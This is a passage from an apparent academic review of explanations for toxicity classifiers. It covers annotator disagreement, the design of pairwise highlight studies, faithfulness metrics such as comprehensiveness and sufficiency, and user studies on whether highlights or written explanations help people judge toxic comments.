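Annotators' backgrounds and political views affect which comments they find toxic. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts, three from members of the targeted group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed about 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts targeting Asian people. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that conservative raters considered posts in African American English more racist than other raters did.

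The choice of annotators could change which model's highlights are rated more reasonable. Logistic regression tends to highlight the names of groups and can't distinguish a slur used as an insult from one used as a friendly term within the group. Members of these groups may be more likely to object to such highlights, so a panel without them could rate logistic regression too highly.

But members of the same group can disagree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge tweets and other texts containing slurs that parts of their own communities have reclaimed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.06 to 0.21. Some of the disagreement probably arose because a text often doesn't show who wrote it or for whom. The exact figures are uncertain with so few annotators, but one or two members clearly can't represent the views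 of a whole community.

People can also agree on a label and still mark different words. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues asked 744 people, in six groups defined by age and ethnicity, to mark words in film and product reviews and common-sense questions. Even where all six groups chose the same label, they often marked different words. The words that most influenced 16 neural models' predictions generally matched the marks of older or white annotators best. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged 0.05 in token F1, about as large as some of the differences between toxicity models. The researchers didn't include a linear model, so it isn't clear whether an unrepresentative panel would favour either kind of model.

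Averaging votes across comments can hide differences between groups of annotators. If women preferred BERT's highlight on one comment and men preferred logistic regression's, and these preferences reversed on the next comment, the combined votes would show no difference between women and men. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, describe this problem for toxicity ratings and propose comparing the groups within each comment before combining the results. They estimate that doing this reliably takes no more than about 20 annotators per comment. With only five or six, they found comments where no grouping of the annotators could fully explain the polarisation.

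### Ties, disagreements and chance agreement

Researchers can drop ties or count each one as half a vote for each model. Dropping them shows which model people choose when they have a preference, and gives BERT 69% of the votes on both the news comments and the tweets in Xiang and colleagues' study. Splitting them gives BERT 66.5% on the comments and 61.4% on the tweets. Both methods are legitimate, but researchers should choose one before they see the results. They should also offer "both good" and "both bad" as separate answers, since a platform would care about the difference.

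Disagreements are different from ties, because neither annotator has said that the two models' words are equally reasonable. Leaving disagreements out, as Xiang and colleagues did, can exaggerate a preference, because the remaining comments are the ones where the choice was clearest. Suppose two people each independently choose BERT on 60% of comments and logistic regression on 40%. They both choose BERT 36% of the time and both choose logistic regression 16% of the time, so BERT's share of the agreed cases is 36/52, or 69%, even though each annotator prefers it only 60% of the time. The exaggeration is smaller if the annotators agree more often than they would by chance.

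To correct agreement for chance, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both people answered at random at their usual rates. Kappa can be low even when people nearly always agree. If each annotator chooses BERT on 90% of comments, $p_e$ is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, although both clearly prefer BERT. It is best to report observed agreement and kappa, along with how often people chose each answer.

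### How many comments and how many people

The number of decided pairs that a study needs depends on how strong the preference is. Let $p$ be the true share of decided pairs that one model wins. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% at the 5% significance level, a study needs approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

decided pairs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The table also gives the number of comments needed if one person judges each comment, using the shares of ties that Xiang and colleagues found overall (22%) and on tweets (40%).

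| True preference | Decided pairs | Comments if 22% are ties | Comments if 40% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69/31 | 52 | 67 | 87 |
| 60/40 | 195 | 250 | 325 |
| 55/45 | 785 | 1,010 | 1,310 |

Detecting a 55/45 preference takes a study about four times as large as detecting a 60/40 one. The roughly 370 decided pairs in Xiang and colleagues' study were plenty to detect a 69/31 preference, but too few to detect 55/45 reliably.

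The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, which isn't true if the same people judge many comments. Suppose people differ in how often they would choose BERT, with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With two annotators, the choice of people alone gives a standard error of about 7 points, however many comments they judge. With 40 annotators, it falls to 1.6 points. A study therefore needs more annotators to generalise more safely to other people, because adding comments only helps it generalise to other comments.

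Several judgements of the same comment overlap in a similar way. If each comment receives $c$ decided judgements and each annotator gives $a$, the effective number of independent judgements is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (c-1)\rho_c + (a-1)\rho_a}$$

where $\rho_c$ is the correlation between judgements of the same comment and $\rho_a$ the correlation between judgements by the same person. If two annotators each give 300 decided judgements of the same comments, and the correlations are 0.3 and 0.05, the 600 judgements are worth only about 37 independent ones.

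### A design for a fair test

A fair test needs two comparisons. In one, a logistic regression and a BERT both learn only from the labels of whole comments. In the other, a linear model and a BERT also learn from the words people marked. All the models should train on the same comments. The researchers could score the words with the saliency method that, when applied to a logistic regression, reproduces each word's contribution to the model's output. If they try several methods for BERT, they should choose between them on separate comments and do the same for the linear model.

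For each comparison, the researchers would draw 400 comments that both models flagged. Half would be toxic and half would be false alarms, and half of each set would contain a word from a list of common insults. This gives four groups of 100: open insults, implicit abuse, harmless uses of insulting words, and other false alarms. The researchers should record how often the two models highlight exactly the same words, and count those comments as ties without showing them to the annotators. They should report results for each group separately, and weight the groups by how often they occur among flagged comments when calculating an overall result.

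Annotators would first decide whether each comment is toxic, without seeing any highlights. They would then see two copies of it side by side, one highlighted by each model, in random order. Both copies would have the same number of words highlighted in the same colour, and only words that push the model towards "toxic" would be eligible. The number would depend on the comment's length and be based on how many words people mark in similar comments. Annotators would choose which highlight gives the more reasonable justification for flagging the comment, or answer "both good" or "both bad". A smaller follow-up could let each model set its own number of words, to test whether one model's choice of how many to highlight is better.

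Six people would judge each comment, and if the comment attacks a group, three of them would belong to that group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) is a useful starting point because it includes ratings of Civil Comments posts by African American and LGBTQ raters. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues limited their participants to 20 sentences, partly so that nobody had to read too much abuse. The two comparisons would need 4,800 judgements, which with the same limit means 240 people, each judging ten comments per comparison.

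If half the judgements were ties, each comparison would have 1,200 decided judgements, three per comment and five per person. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between judgements of the same comment and 0.1 between judgements by the same person, these would provide about as much information as 600 independent judgements. That is enough to detect an overall preference of about 56/44 before any weighting, and about 60/40 within each group of 100 comments. Easy insults would produce more ties, so a pilot study should check whether that group needs more comments.

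The analysis should allow for differences between both people and comments, as Schuff and colleagues did in their study of coloured words. For annotator $i$ and comment $j$, the researchers could model the probability $p_{ij}$ of choosing BERT in a decided pair as

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta + u_i + v_j$$

where $u_i$ is the annotator's general leaning towards BERT and $v_j$ is the comment's. The average preference is $\beta$. It is 0 if a typical annotator has no preference on a typical comment, and about 0.41 if that annotator would choose BERT 60% of the time. Like Lai and colleagues, the researchers should publish their hypotheses before collecting any judgements, and they should include the rules for ties and for comments that annotators don't consider toxic.

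## Whether a reasonable-looking highlight is true to the model

A fair test like this would show which model's highlights people find more reasonable, but not how much the highlighted words affected the model's decision. Researchers have to test the model itself to find that out.

### When an honest highlight looks worse than a false one

Suppose a logistic regression trained on biased data gives "gay" a weight of 3.0 and "idiot" only 0.5, with an intercept of −1.5 and no weight on other words. For "My gay neighbour is an idiot", the total is 2.0 and the probability of "toxic" is 0.88. An accurate one-word highlight would be "gay", and most annotators would object to it.

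Suppose the platform keeps this model but lets a separate program, trained on words that people marked, choose the highlight. The program picks "idiot", which looks far more sensible and would easily win a pairwise test. But if the commenter removes "idiot" and posts again, the probability is still 0.82. Removing "gay" would have lowered it to 0.27. The better-looking highlight misleads the commenter and hides the bias from the developers.

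A highlight that accurately shows the model's reliance on an identity term can still look reasonable, because people mark such terms themselves when a post attacks a group. In HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues found "white" among the three content words people marked most often in offensive posts. Annotators might therefore accept a highlight on a group's name in an abusive post, even if the model reacts to that name in every post. They would notice the problem only in a harmless post, which is another reason to include false alarms in these studies.

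Training on human marks can make highlights look better without making them more faithful. Mathew and colleagues trained one recurrent network only on post labels and trained another to also match its attention weights to the words people had marked. This training greatly improved the match with human marks, raising the AUPRC from 0.643 to 0.841. But deleting the five words with the most attention lowered both networks' confidence in their predictions by almost the same amount, 0.278 and 0.281. With BERT, the same kind of training worsened the match, lowering the AUPRC from 0.778 to 0.626. The researchers had chosen the strength of this training to improve classification, not explanations.

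The max pooling in Xiang and colleagues' BERT gives some protection against this problem, but only for the top word.

### Why approval can't measure faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers shouldn't use human judgement to measure faithfulness. To tell whether a highlight reflects a model's reasoning, people would need to know how the model reasons, and then they wouldn't need the highlight. Researchers can't use the words people mark as an answer key either, because when the model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation should differ from them.

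They apply the same argument to experiments that measure whether explanations help people make better decisions. A system could highlight random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights because they would trust the system less when it highlighted punctuation. But they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its output.

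Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about people who accept a convincing explanation without question. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a plausible but unfaithful explanation for it. The judge might be better off with an obviously bad explanation.

One reply is that a platform owes its users a justification they can understand, which a faithful account of the model may not provide. Risch, Ruff and Krestel (2020), in *Explaining Offensive Language Detection*, point out that users who get no reasons can't understand or follow a platform's rules. A list of forty small weights would be faithful, but it wouldn't help these users much. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility and faithfulness serve different purposes, but they object when researchers measure one and claim to have shown the other.

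The reply is right that users need reasons that make sense to them, but those reasons must also be faithful to the model. The commenter who removed "idiot" had received a sensible reason, and the model still flagged the new version. If the faithful highlight is "gay", the platform should correct the model or have a moderator review the comment, rather than highlight a word that looks more reasonable.

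### Deleting words to see what the model used

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight their evidence, proposes two scores for faithfulness. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted label for comment $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the comment without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highlighted words are missing, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, so, confusingly, a low score is good.

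The table gives both scores for the comment about taxing "clueless, irresponsible idiots", using the same invented numbers as before. It again assumes that removing words doesn't change the max-pooling model's scores for the remaining words, and it sets the scores of ordinary words to zero.

| Highlight | Logistic regression: comprehensiveness | Logistic regression: sufficiency | Max pooling: comprehensiveness | Max pooling: sufficiency |
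|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots, clueless, irresponsible | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| idiots | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| tax | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The three insults do well for both models and "tax" does badly, as it should. But "idiots" alone gets a comprehensiveness of only 0.16 with max pooling, even though it is the word that set the score, because once it is deleted, "clueless" sets the score at 0.81. Deletion tests assume that each part of the text contributes independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption. Logistic regression on single words satisfies it exactly, up to the final sigmoid, but neural models generally don't, so deletion tests suit linear models better.

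Even so, logistic regression is guaranteed to pass only if the explanation shows all its terms. With the intercept and every word's contribution, anyone can recompute the probability. A three-word highlight guarantees only that deleting any other three words would not lower the score more. If a comment has forty words that contribute 0.1 each and the intercept is again −1.5, the probability is 0.92. Deleting three of the words lowers it to 0.90, and keeping only those three gives 0.23. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.02 and sufficiency 0.69, about as bad as for "tax" in the table, even though the weights behind the highlight are exact.

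Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, and logistic regression is a good example of why. They also expect any simplified explanation to lose some information, so they would rather measure how faithful it is than classify it as faithful or unfaithful. By that measure, the faithfulness of logistic regression's highlights varies from one comment to the next.

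The number of highlighted words matters for every model, so *ERASER* uses the average number that people marked in each dataset. It also offers a version that averages the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. For comparison, it reports results for random word scores. It describes the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

Deleting words also creates texts unlike those the model learned from. This can affect even a logistic regression that uses word pairs. For example, deleting "at all" from "not at all stupid" creates the pair "not stupid", which wasn't in the comment. A neural network's confidence may drop simply because the remaining text is garbled.

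*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this weakness on purpose. It added a program that changes the output only when it detects missing words. On a task about the results of clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's F1 stayed at 58.2. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Nobody is likely to do this by accident, but it shows that a high score alone doesn't prove that a highlight is faithful.

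Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can also disagree. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a BERT model that sacrifices a little accuracy so that its highlights better match human marks. On HateXplain, this model had better sufficiency but worse comprehensiveness than Mathew and colleagues' BERT, so it is unclear which model's highlights were more faithful.

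More plausible highlights also don't reliably get better faithfulness scores. Across the versions of its models on HateXplain, *Disagreeing Rationales* found that a higher AUPRC tended to go with lower comprehensiveness (a correlation of −0.28) and higher, meaning worse, sufficiency (0.57). With only about ten versions, both correlations could be due to chance, but they don't support using a match with human marks in place of a faithfulness test.

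### Deletion tests on toxic comments

Risch and colleagues ran deletion tests on toxic comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. They trained two simple models, naive Bayes and a linear support vector machine (SVM), and two recurrent networks, one with attention. In naive Bayes, as in logistic regression, each word counts for the same amount whatever the context.

They took naive Bayes's word scores from its own probabilities and the attention network's from its attention weights. For the SVM and the other recurrent network, they scored words with both LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards from the model's output, dividing it among the parts of each layer until every word has a share.

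For each classifier, the researchers took the comments it had correctly called toxic and deleted the highest-scoring words one by one. With every classifier, deleting four words changed the verdict on more than 80% of the comments. The researchers attribute this to swear words, which all the classifiers pick up. For plain insults, then, the words people would choose are mostly the words the models use. But the researchers don't report the effect of deleting four random words, which would be a useful comparison for short comments.

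The SVM's accuracy fell fastest, but Risch and colleagues call this misleading as evidence that the linear model had the most faithful highlights, because each classifier started with a different set of comments. The recurrent networks had correctly flagged some comments that are toxic only in context, and deleting a few words is less likely to make those harmless. Using only the comments that every classifier caught would have left mostly the easy ones.

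This may not be the whole explanation. The SVM caught 66% of the toxic comments and the recurrent networks 68% and 70%, and the researchers describe the overlap between these sets as large. The SVM's score is a sum, so deleting the words with the largest terms lowers it fastest. In a recurrent network, deleting one word can change the effect of the others. The SVM might therefore have led even if the neural networks' explanations had been just as accurate.

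The test may favour LIME too, because LIME chooses its words by deleting parts of the text and seeing how the output changes. LIME and LRP gave almost identical results for the SVM but differed considerably for the recurrent network. LIME also took up to 40 times as long.

The neural model did better in Risch and colleagues' other test. They scaled each word's representation by its relevance score, added up the results for each comment, and checked how well a simple classifier could recover the model's prediction from the total. With LRP, the classifier recovered 99.7% of the recurrent network's predictions and 93.4% of the SVM's. But LRP gives positive scores to evidence for "toxic" and negative scores to evidence against it, so the signs alone may reveal much of the prediction, and a high result doesn't show that the right words received the scores.

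Naive Bayes did worst on this test, at 82.3%, and its highlights show that a simple model can still have poor explanations. In one comment, it marked "fool" but also "killed", which wasn't toxic in context, and rare words such as "Sarsa" and "wazir". A word equally common in toxic and harmless comments scores about 0.5 on its scale, even though such a word doesn't affect the decision. In the same comment, the attention network marked only "fool" and "ignorant", much as a person would. But in harmless comments it often marked punctuation, because its attention weights have to add up to 1.

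### Showing people true and random highlights

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested whether people trust a classifier more when its highlights are faithful. Papenmeier's thesis gives the experiment's full results. Of 327 participants, 286 finished and passed an attention check. They played the role of a social media administrator at a youth TV channel and labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. They then labelled the same tweets again, this time seeing a classifier's verdict. The instructions called the second set "very similar" rather than identical, so that people would feel free to change their answers.

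The researchers wanted classifiers with accuracies of about 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. The first was a neural network that reached 0.97, and L2X chose its highlights. The second was a deliberately weakened logistic regression that reached 0.76. The third was the same kind of neural network trained on reversed labels, which made it wrong 97% of the time. Each classifier was shown with true highlights, random highlights or none, which gave nine groups of 30 to 38 people. True and random highlights each marked four words.

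To check that the true highlights were faithful, Papenmeier gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. The accurate network's classification matched its original one on 97% of the test tweets, logistic regression's on 100% and the inverted network's on 97%. With four random words, the figures were 74%, 77% and 72%.

Logistic regression was bound to get a perfect score. Its weights were all +1 or −1, and the highlight contained only words that supported the verdict, so those words alone would always produce the same verdict. If eight words in a tweet pointed to "offensive" and seven pointed the other way, the highlight would show four of the eight and pass the test, but participants would not know how close the decision was.

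The table shows participants' average ratings from the thesis on five-point scales. Higher numbers mean more trust or a stronger feeling of understanding the system.

| Classifier | Trust: true highlights | Trust: random | Trust: none | Understanding: true highlights | Understanding: random | Understanding: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (0.97) | 2.68 | 2.68 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.73 | 4.15 |
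| Logistic regression (0.76) | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 | 3.82 | 2.94 | 3.70 |
| Inverted neural network (0.03) | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.02 | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.94 |

Accuracy had the largest effect on trust. Faithfulness mattered only for logistic regression, where random highlights lowered trust significantly and true ones left it unchanged. With the accurate network, true and random highlights lowered trust equally. No highlight rescued the inverted network, and people felt they understood it least when they saw its true highlights. (The thesis's discussion has this the other way round, but it contradicts the table.)

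Highlights that were true to the model never raised trust. Papenmeier suggests that people who see only correct verdicts assume the classifier thinks as they do, and that the highlighted words then show them it doesn't. If so, lower trust could be a sign that the highlights helped people see how the classifier works. The study can't confirm this, because it measured how well people felt they understood the classifier, not how well they actually understood it.

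Papenmeier also counted the people who changed a correct label to match a model's wrong verdict. With the accurate network, 4 of 14 people did so when they saw faithful highlights, 2 of 17 when they saw random highlights and 1 of 23 when they saw none. These counts exclude participants who never saw the network make a mistake. Faithful highlights may have made the network's errors more persuasive, but the evidence is limited because only seven people changed their labels this way.

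The experiment can't rank linear models against neural ones, because model type and accuracy varied together. Everyone who saw logistic regression saw a classifier with an accuracy of 0.76, and nobody saw a neural network with similar accuracy. Before Papenmeier weakened it, the logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.97 on its training data, so a comparison at similar accuracy was probably possible.

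Random highlights are unfaithful to the model, but they also usually look senseless, which may be why they lowered people's trust in logistic regression. Separating the effect of unfaithfulness from that of looking senseless would require highlights that look sensible but have nothing to do with the model's decision. Papenmeier's thesis leaves that test to future research.

### Explanations written by language models

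A language model can easily write an explanation that sounds sensible but has nothing to do with a classifier's decision. *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, tested whether people can tell when this happens. For 100 texts from three collections of hateful or abusive posts, eight participants saw either BERT's label alone, an explanation by a GPT model, a GPT explanation of BERT's label, or a GPT explanation that also used SHAP scores for the words. They rated each one for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness.

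All three kinds of written explanation got higher ratings than the bare label. Participants trusted wrong classifications almost as much as correct ones, with ratings 96–98% as high. Their faithfulness ratings barely correlated with Aziz's measure of faithfulness (below 0.03 in every case).

For that last result, Aziz defined true faithfulness by the words that people had marked in HateXplain. This measures plausibility, the kind of standard that Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. The result shows that participants' ratings didn't follow the human marks, but it doesn't directly support Jacovi and Goldberg, because it can't show whether participants would have recognised an explanation that reflected the model's calculation. The finding about trust in wrong classifications doesn't have this problem, although it comes from only eight people.

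*HateXScore* tests faithfulness by changing the input instead. A language model labels a post and explains its decision. A program then masks the words quoted in the explanation and gets a new probability from the model. For a post the model called hateful, the quotation score is the size of the change in probability. The full score averages this with three other checks: whether the explanation states a conclusion, whether it names a protected group, and whether these parts are consistent.

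Accurate models didn't always quote words that affected their labels. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, Mistral-7B labelled 85% of the posts correctly but had a quotation score of only 0.16. GPT-4o labelled 92% correctly and scored 0.81. On HateXplain, Gemma's accuracy rose from 31% to 57% between the smallest and largest versions, but its quotation score rose only from 0.29 to 0.37.

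The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a model gets credit even when masking the quoted words makes it more confident that the post is hateful. For posts that the model calls harmless, the score is 1 minus the change, so a model can score close to 1 by quoting an irrelevant word.

The three experts who checked GPT-4o's explanations agreed with the automatic quotation scores about as well as with one another (chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 with the scores included and 0.76 among the experts alone). But they had to judge whether the quoted text influenced the prediction without seeing what happened when it was removed. Their agreement suggests that GPT-4o usually quotes words that matter to it and look important to people, but it doesn't validate the score as a measure of faithfulness.

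The full score may be more useful for finding doubtful labels. When a model's prediction differed from the dataset's label, annotators agreed with the model 75% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 23% of the time otherwise.

Researchers can also test whether a language model's later answers support the reasons it first gave. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested three Llama models and a Ministral model on five datasets, including Civil Comments and HateXplain. Each model first labelled a text as toxic or non-toxic and listed its reasons. The researchers then showed it those reasons and asked whether more were needed. For texts it had labelled toxic, they also asked whether each reason would be enough by itself. For texts it had labelled non-toxic, they left out one reason at a time and asked whether the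 rest were enough.

The first explanations were relevant and sounded plausible, but most of the models gave later answers that didn't support them. Llama 70B's answers supported its full list of reasons more than 90% of the time. Llama 8B rated its list sufficient for about 40–60% of the texts but added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral rated its list sufficient only three times across all the datasets. Even Llama 70B usually rated a single reason as not enough to make a text toxic.

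Some of these answers may be reasonable. Mothilal and colleagues assume that any one reason for calling a text toxic should be enough, but a model might list "it uses a crude word" and "it is aimed at another user" as reasons that are enough only together. The smaller models also often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question, which may reflect how well they follow instructions more than what their reasons are. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better. But consistent answers wouldn't prove that the reasons are faithful, since a model could give the same false reason every time.

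## Whether highlights help people judge toxic comments

Even a reasonable and faithful highlight may not help people decide whether a comment is toxic. Carton and colleagues tested this most directly in a 2020 experiment that measured how accurately people judged comments with and without highlights. They also compared a neural network's highlights with keywords from logistic regression.

### Guessing what a crowd thought

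Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so the researchers needed a question with a right answer. They chose 96 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages and had 54 people rate each one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Another 480 workers each read 48 of the comments and guessed whether 0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or 75–100% of the raters had called each one toxic. These workers earned $1.25 plus five cents for every correct guess. Random guesses would be right about a quarter of the time.

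The workers were in six groups of 80. Two groups saw no model prediction, and one of these saw highlights. The other four saw the word-mask network's prediction next to each comment. Of these four, one saw no highlight, one saw the network's full highlight, one saw a partial highlight with only the most predictive phrase, and one saw keywords such as "morons" from a logistic regression trained on the same data.

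Carton and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that the network had got wrong. It picked the right quarter for 86% of ordinary comments in the collection, but for only 37.5% of the sample, measured against the new ratings. If the network had been more accurate than people, highlights could have raised people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with it. Because it was so often wrong on this sample, people had to work out when to ignore it. The researchers warned them in the instructions that it was "not entirely reliable".

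### No gain in accuracy

In the table, missed toxicity is the share of toxic comments that people judged non-toxic, and false alarms are the share of non-toxic comments that they judged toxic.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement with the network | Missed toxicity | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
| Full highlight | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
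| Prediction | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlight | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlight | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keywords | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Seeing the network's prediction made people agree with it more often, which helped when the prediction was right and hurt when it was wrong. Highlights didn't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

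Highlights did save time. Showing people the prediction alone slowed them down by 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to weigh it against their own opinion. Adding the full highlight cut the time from 11.87 to 9.95 seconds, which would save about half an hour over 1,000 comments. This result held when the researchers excluded the 22 least accurate workers.

The network's advice could still be useful on a real platform, despite the experiment's results. People could do well on ordinary comments by copying its predictions, though they wouldn't need highlights to do that.

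### Fewer false alarms, more missed toxicity

Highlights without a prediction changed the kinds of mistakes people made. Missed toxicity rose from 0.276 to 0.353 and false alarms fell from 0.179 to 0.133, both significant changes. One way to interpret this is with signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say "yes". It measures the ability as

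$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of toxic comments that people recognise, $F$ is the false alarm rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means guessing.

The averages in the table give a $d'$ of 1.51 for people who saw only the comments and 1.49 for those who also saw highlights. The other four groups fall between 1.48 and 1.56, while the network scores only 1.0. These figures are rough because they come from group averages rather than each person's answers. But they suggest that highlights hardly affected how well people recognised toxic comments, and mainly made them more reluctant to call a comment toxic.

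This may be because the network highlights nothing in a comment it predicts is non-toxic. Among people who saw predictions, highlights made them less likely to agree with a prediction of "toxic" and more likely to agree with "non-toxic". People could decide that a red phrase wasn't so bad, but an unmarked comment gave them no phrase to dispute. Carton and colleagues also suspect that people paid less attention to the text outside the highlight, which sometimes contained the insult.

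### The network's phrases against logistic regression's keywords

People who saw the network's full highlights were right 52.4% of the time, and those who saw logistic regression's keywords were right 51.8% of the time. This comparison comes closest to testing whether neural highlights lead to better judgements than linear ones. The difference was not significant, but that isn't strong evidence that the two are equally useful.

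The experiment could have missed a difference in accuracy large enough to matter to a platform. The researchers recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, which implies a standard error of about 0.018. The 95% confidence interval for the neural highlights' advantage therefore runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.04. About half the comments had little or nothing highlighted in any version. If highlights affected only the other half, an overall advantage of 0.04 would mean an advantage of 0.08 on that half.

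The keywords also came from a different model than the prediction beside them, so logistic regression could highlight a swear word in a comment that the network classified as harmless. A fair comparison would need a group that saw logistic regression's own prediction with its keywords. It would also help to show some people the keywords without any prediction, as the researchers did with the full highlights.

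Carton and colleagues conclude that simple highlighting can be as effective as sophisticated methods if it catches enough of the relevant content. This is sensible practical advice because keyword highlights are easy to produce and there is no sign that they made people less accurate. But the data don't rule out a moderate advantage for either method.

### Why people can prefer a highlight that doesn't help them

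Xiang and colleagues' annotators preferred BERT's words to logistic regression's by more than two to one. This doesn't contradict Carton and colleagues' result, because the two groups had different tasks. The annotators chose the better reason for calling a comment toxic, while the Mechanical Turk workers guessed how many people would object to it. A worker could know that "morons" is the offensive word and still not know whether 40% or 60% of readers would object.

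The workers could also read the whole comment. Most would notice "morons" on their own, so highlighting it would add little. One highlight can be a clearly better justification than another without showing readers anything they had missed.

The studies also used different neural models. Xiang and colleagues trained BERT on words that people had marked, whereas Carton and colleagues did not train their recurrent network this way. BERT's highlights might improve people's judgements, but nobody seems to have tested this.

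*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) measured both opinions and performance in the same people, but on a different task. Each of the 136 participants checked eight answers to questions about short passages of text, and four of the eight were wrong. Some participants saw words that other people had highlighted to justify an answer, some saw words chosen by one of two methods for explaining BERT, and others saw written explanations or no explanation. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

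People rated the human highlights as significantly more helpful than the machine ones, but weren't more accurate at checking the answers with them. They were right 72% of the time with human highlights, 73% and 81% with the two machine methods, and 79% with no highlights. These differences could easily be due to chance. Integrated gradients, the method with the highest accuracy, had the lowest helpfulness ratings. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people who found its highlights unhelpful checked the answers more carefully.

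In the experiment, people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (correlation −0.38), as did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). Trust may not have caused the mistakes, since people who spotted wrong answers had good reason to trust the AI less. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so distrust helped more than it would with an accurate system. Even so, the study shows that asking people which highlights help them is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions.

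### Explaining what a comment implies

Highlights help little when no single word is offensive. In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested written explanations that name the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies. They asked 454 Mechanical Turk workers to moderate 30 posts by choosing one of four responses, from allowing the post to blocking it. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but weren't.

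| Explanation | All posts | Subtly toxic | Looked toxic but weren't | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Target group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Written by experts | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

The experts' explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points on the harder posts but not on the easy ones, where people didn't need help. GPT-3.5's explanations didn't raise accuracy overall. They were right about only 60% of the subtly toxic posts, and the wrong ones could mislead people. For example, one post describes Alabama as a place "where eharmony and ancestry are the same website", a joke about people marrying their relatives. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8% of people who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with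 55.4% of those who read none.

GPT-4 classified 80% of the subtly toxic posts correctly, and current models are much stronger, so machine explanations would probably do better now. But the experts' explanations were always right and showed whether the post was toxic, so people who simply believed them would always have known the answer. For example, the explanation for a harmless post with a swear word could be "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

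It is therefore unclear how much the reasoning itself helped. Some people saw only the target group, or "N/A" if the post was harmless. This also hinted at the answer, but they did no better than people without explanations, which is some evidence that the reasoning mattered. However, they may not have realised what "N/A" implied.

People took longer to judge posts with any of the three kinds of explanation, even when the explanation was only a word or two. The median time per post was about 15 seconds with an explanation and 10.6 seconds without. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people were thinking harder, and suggest showing explanations only for difficult posts.

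### Labelled highlights for professional moderators

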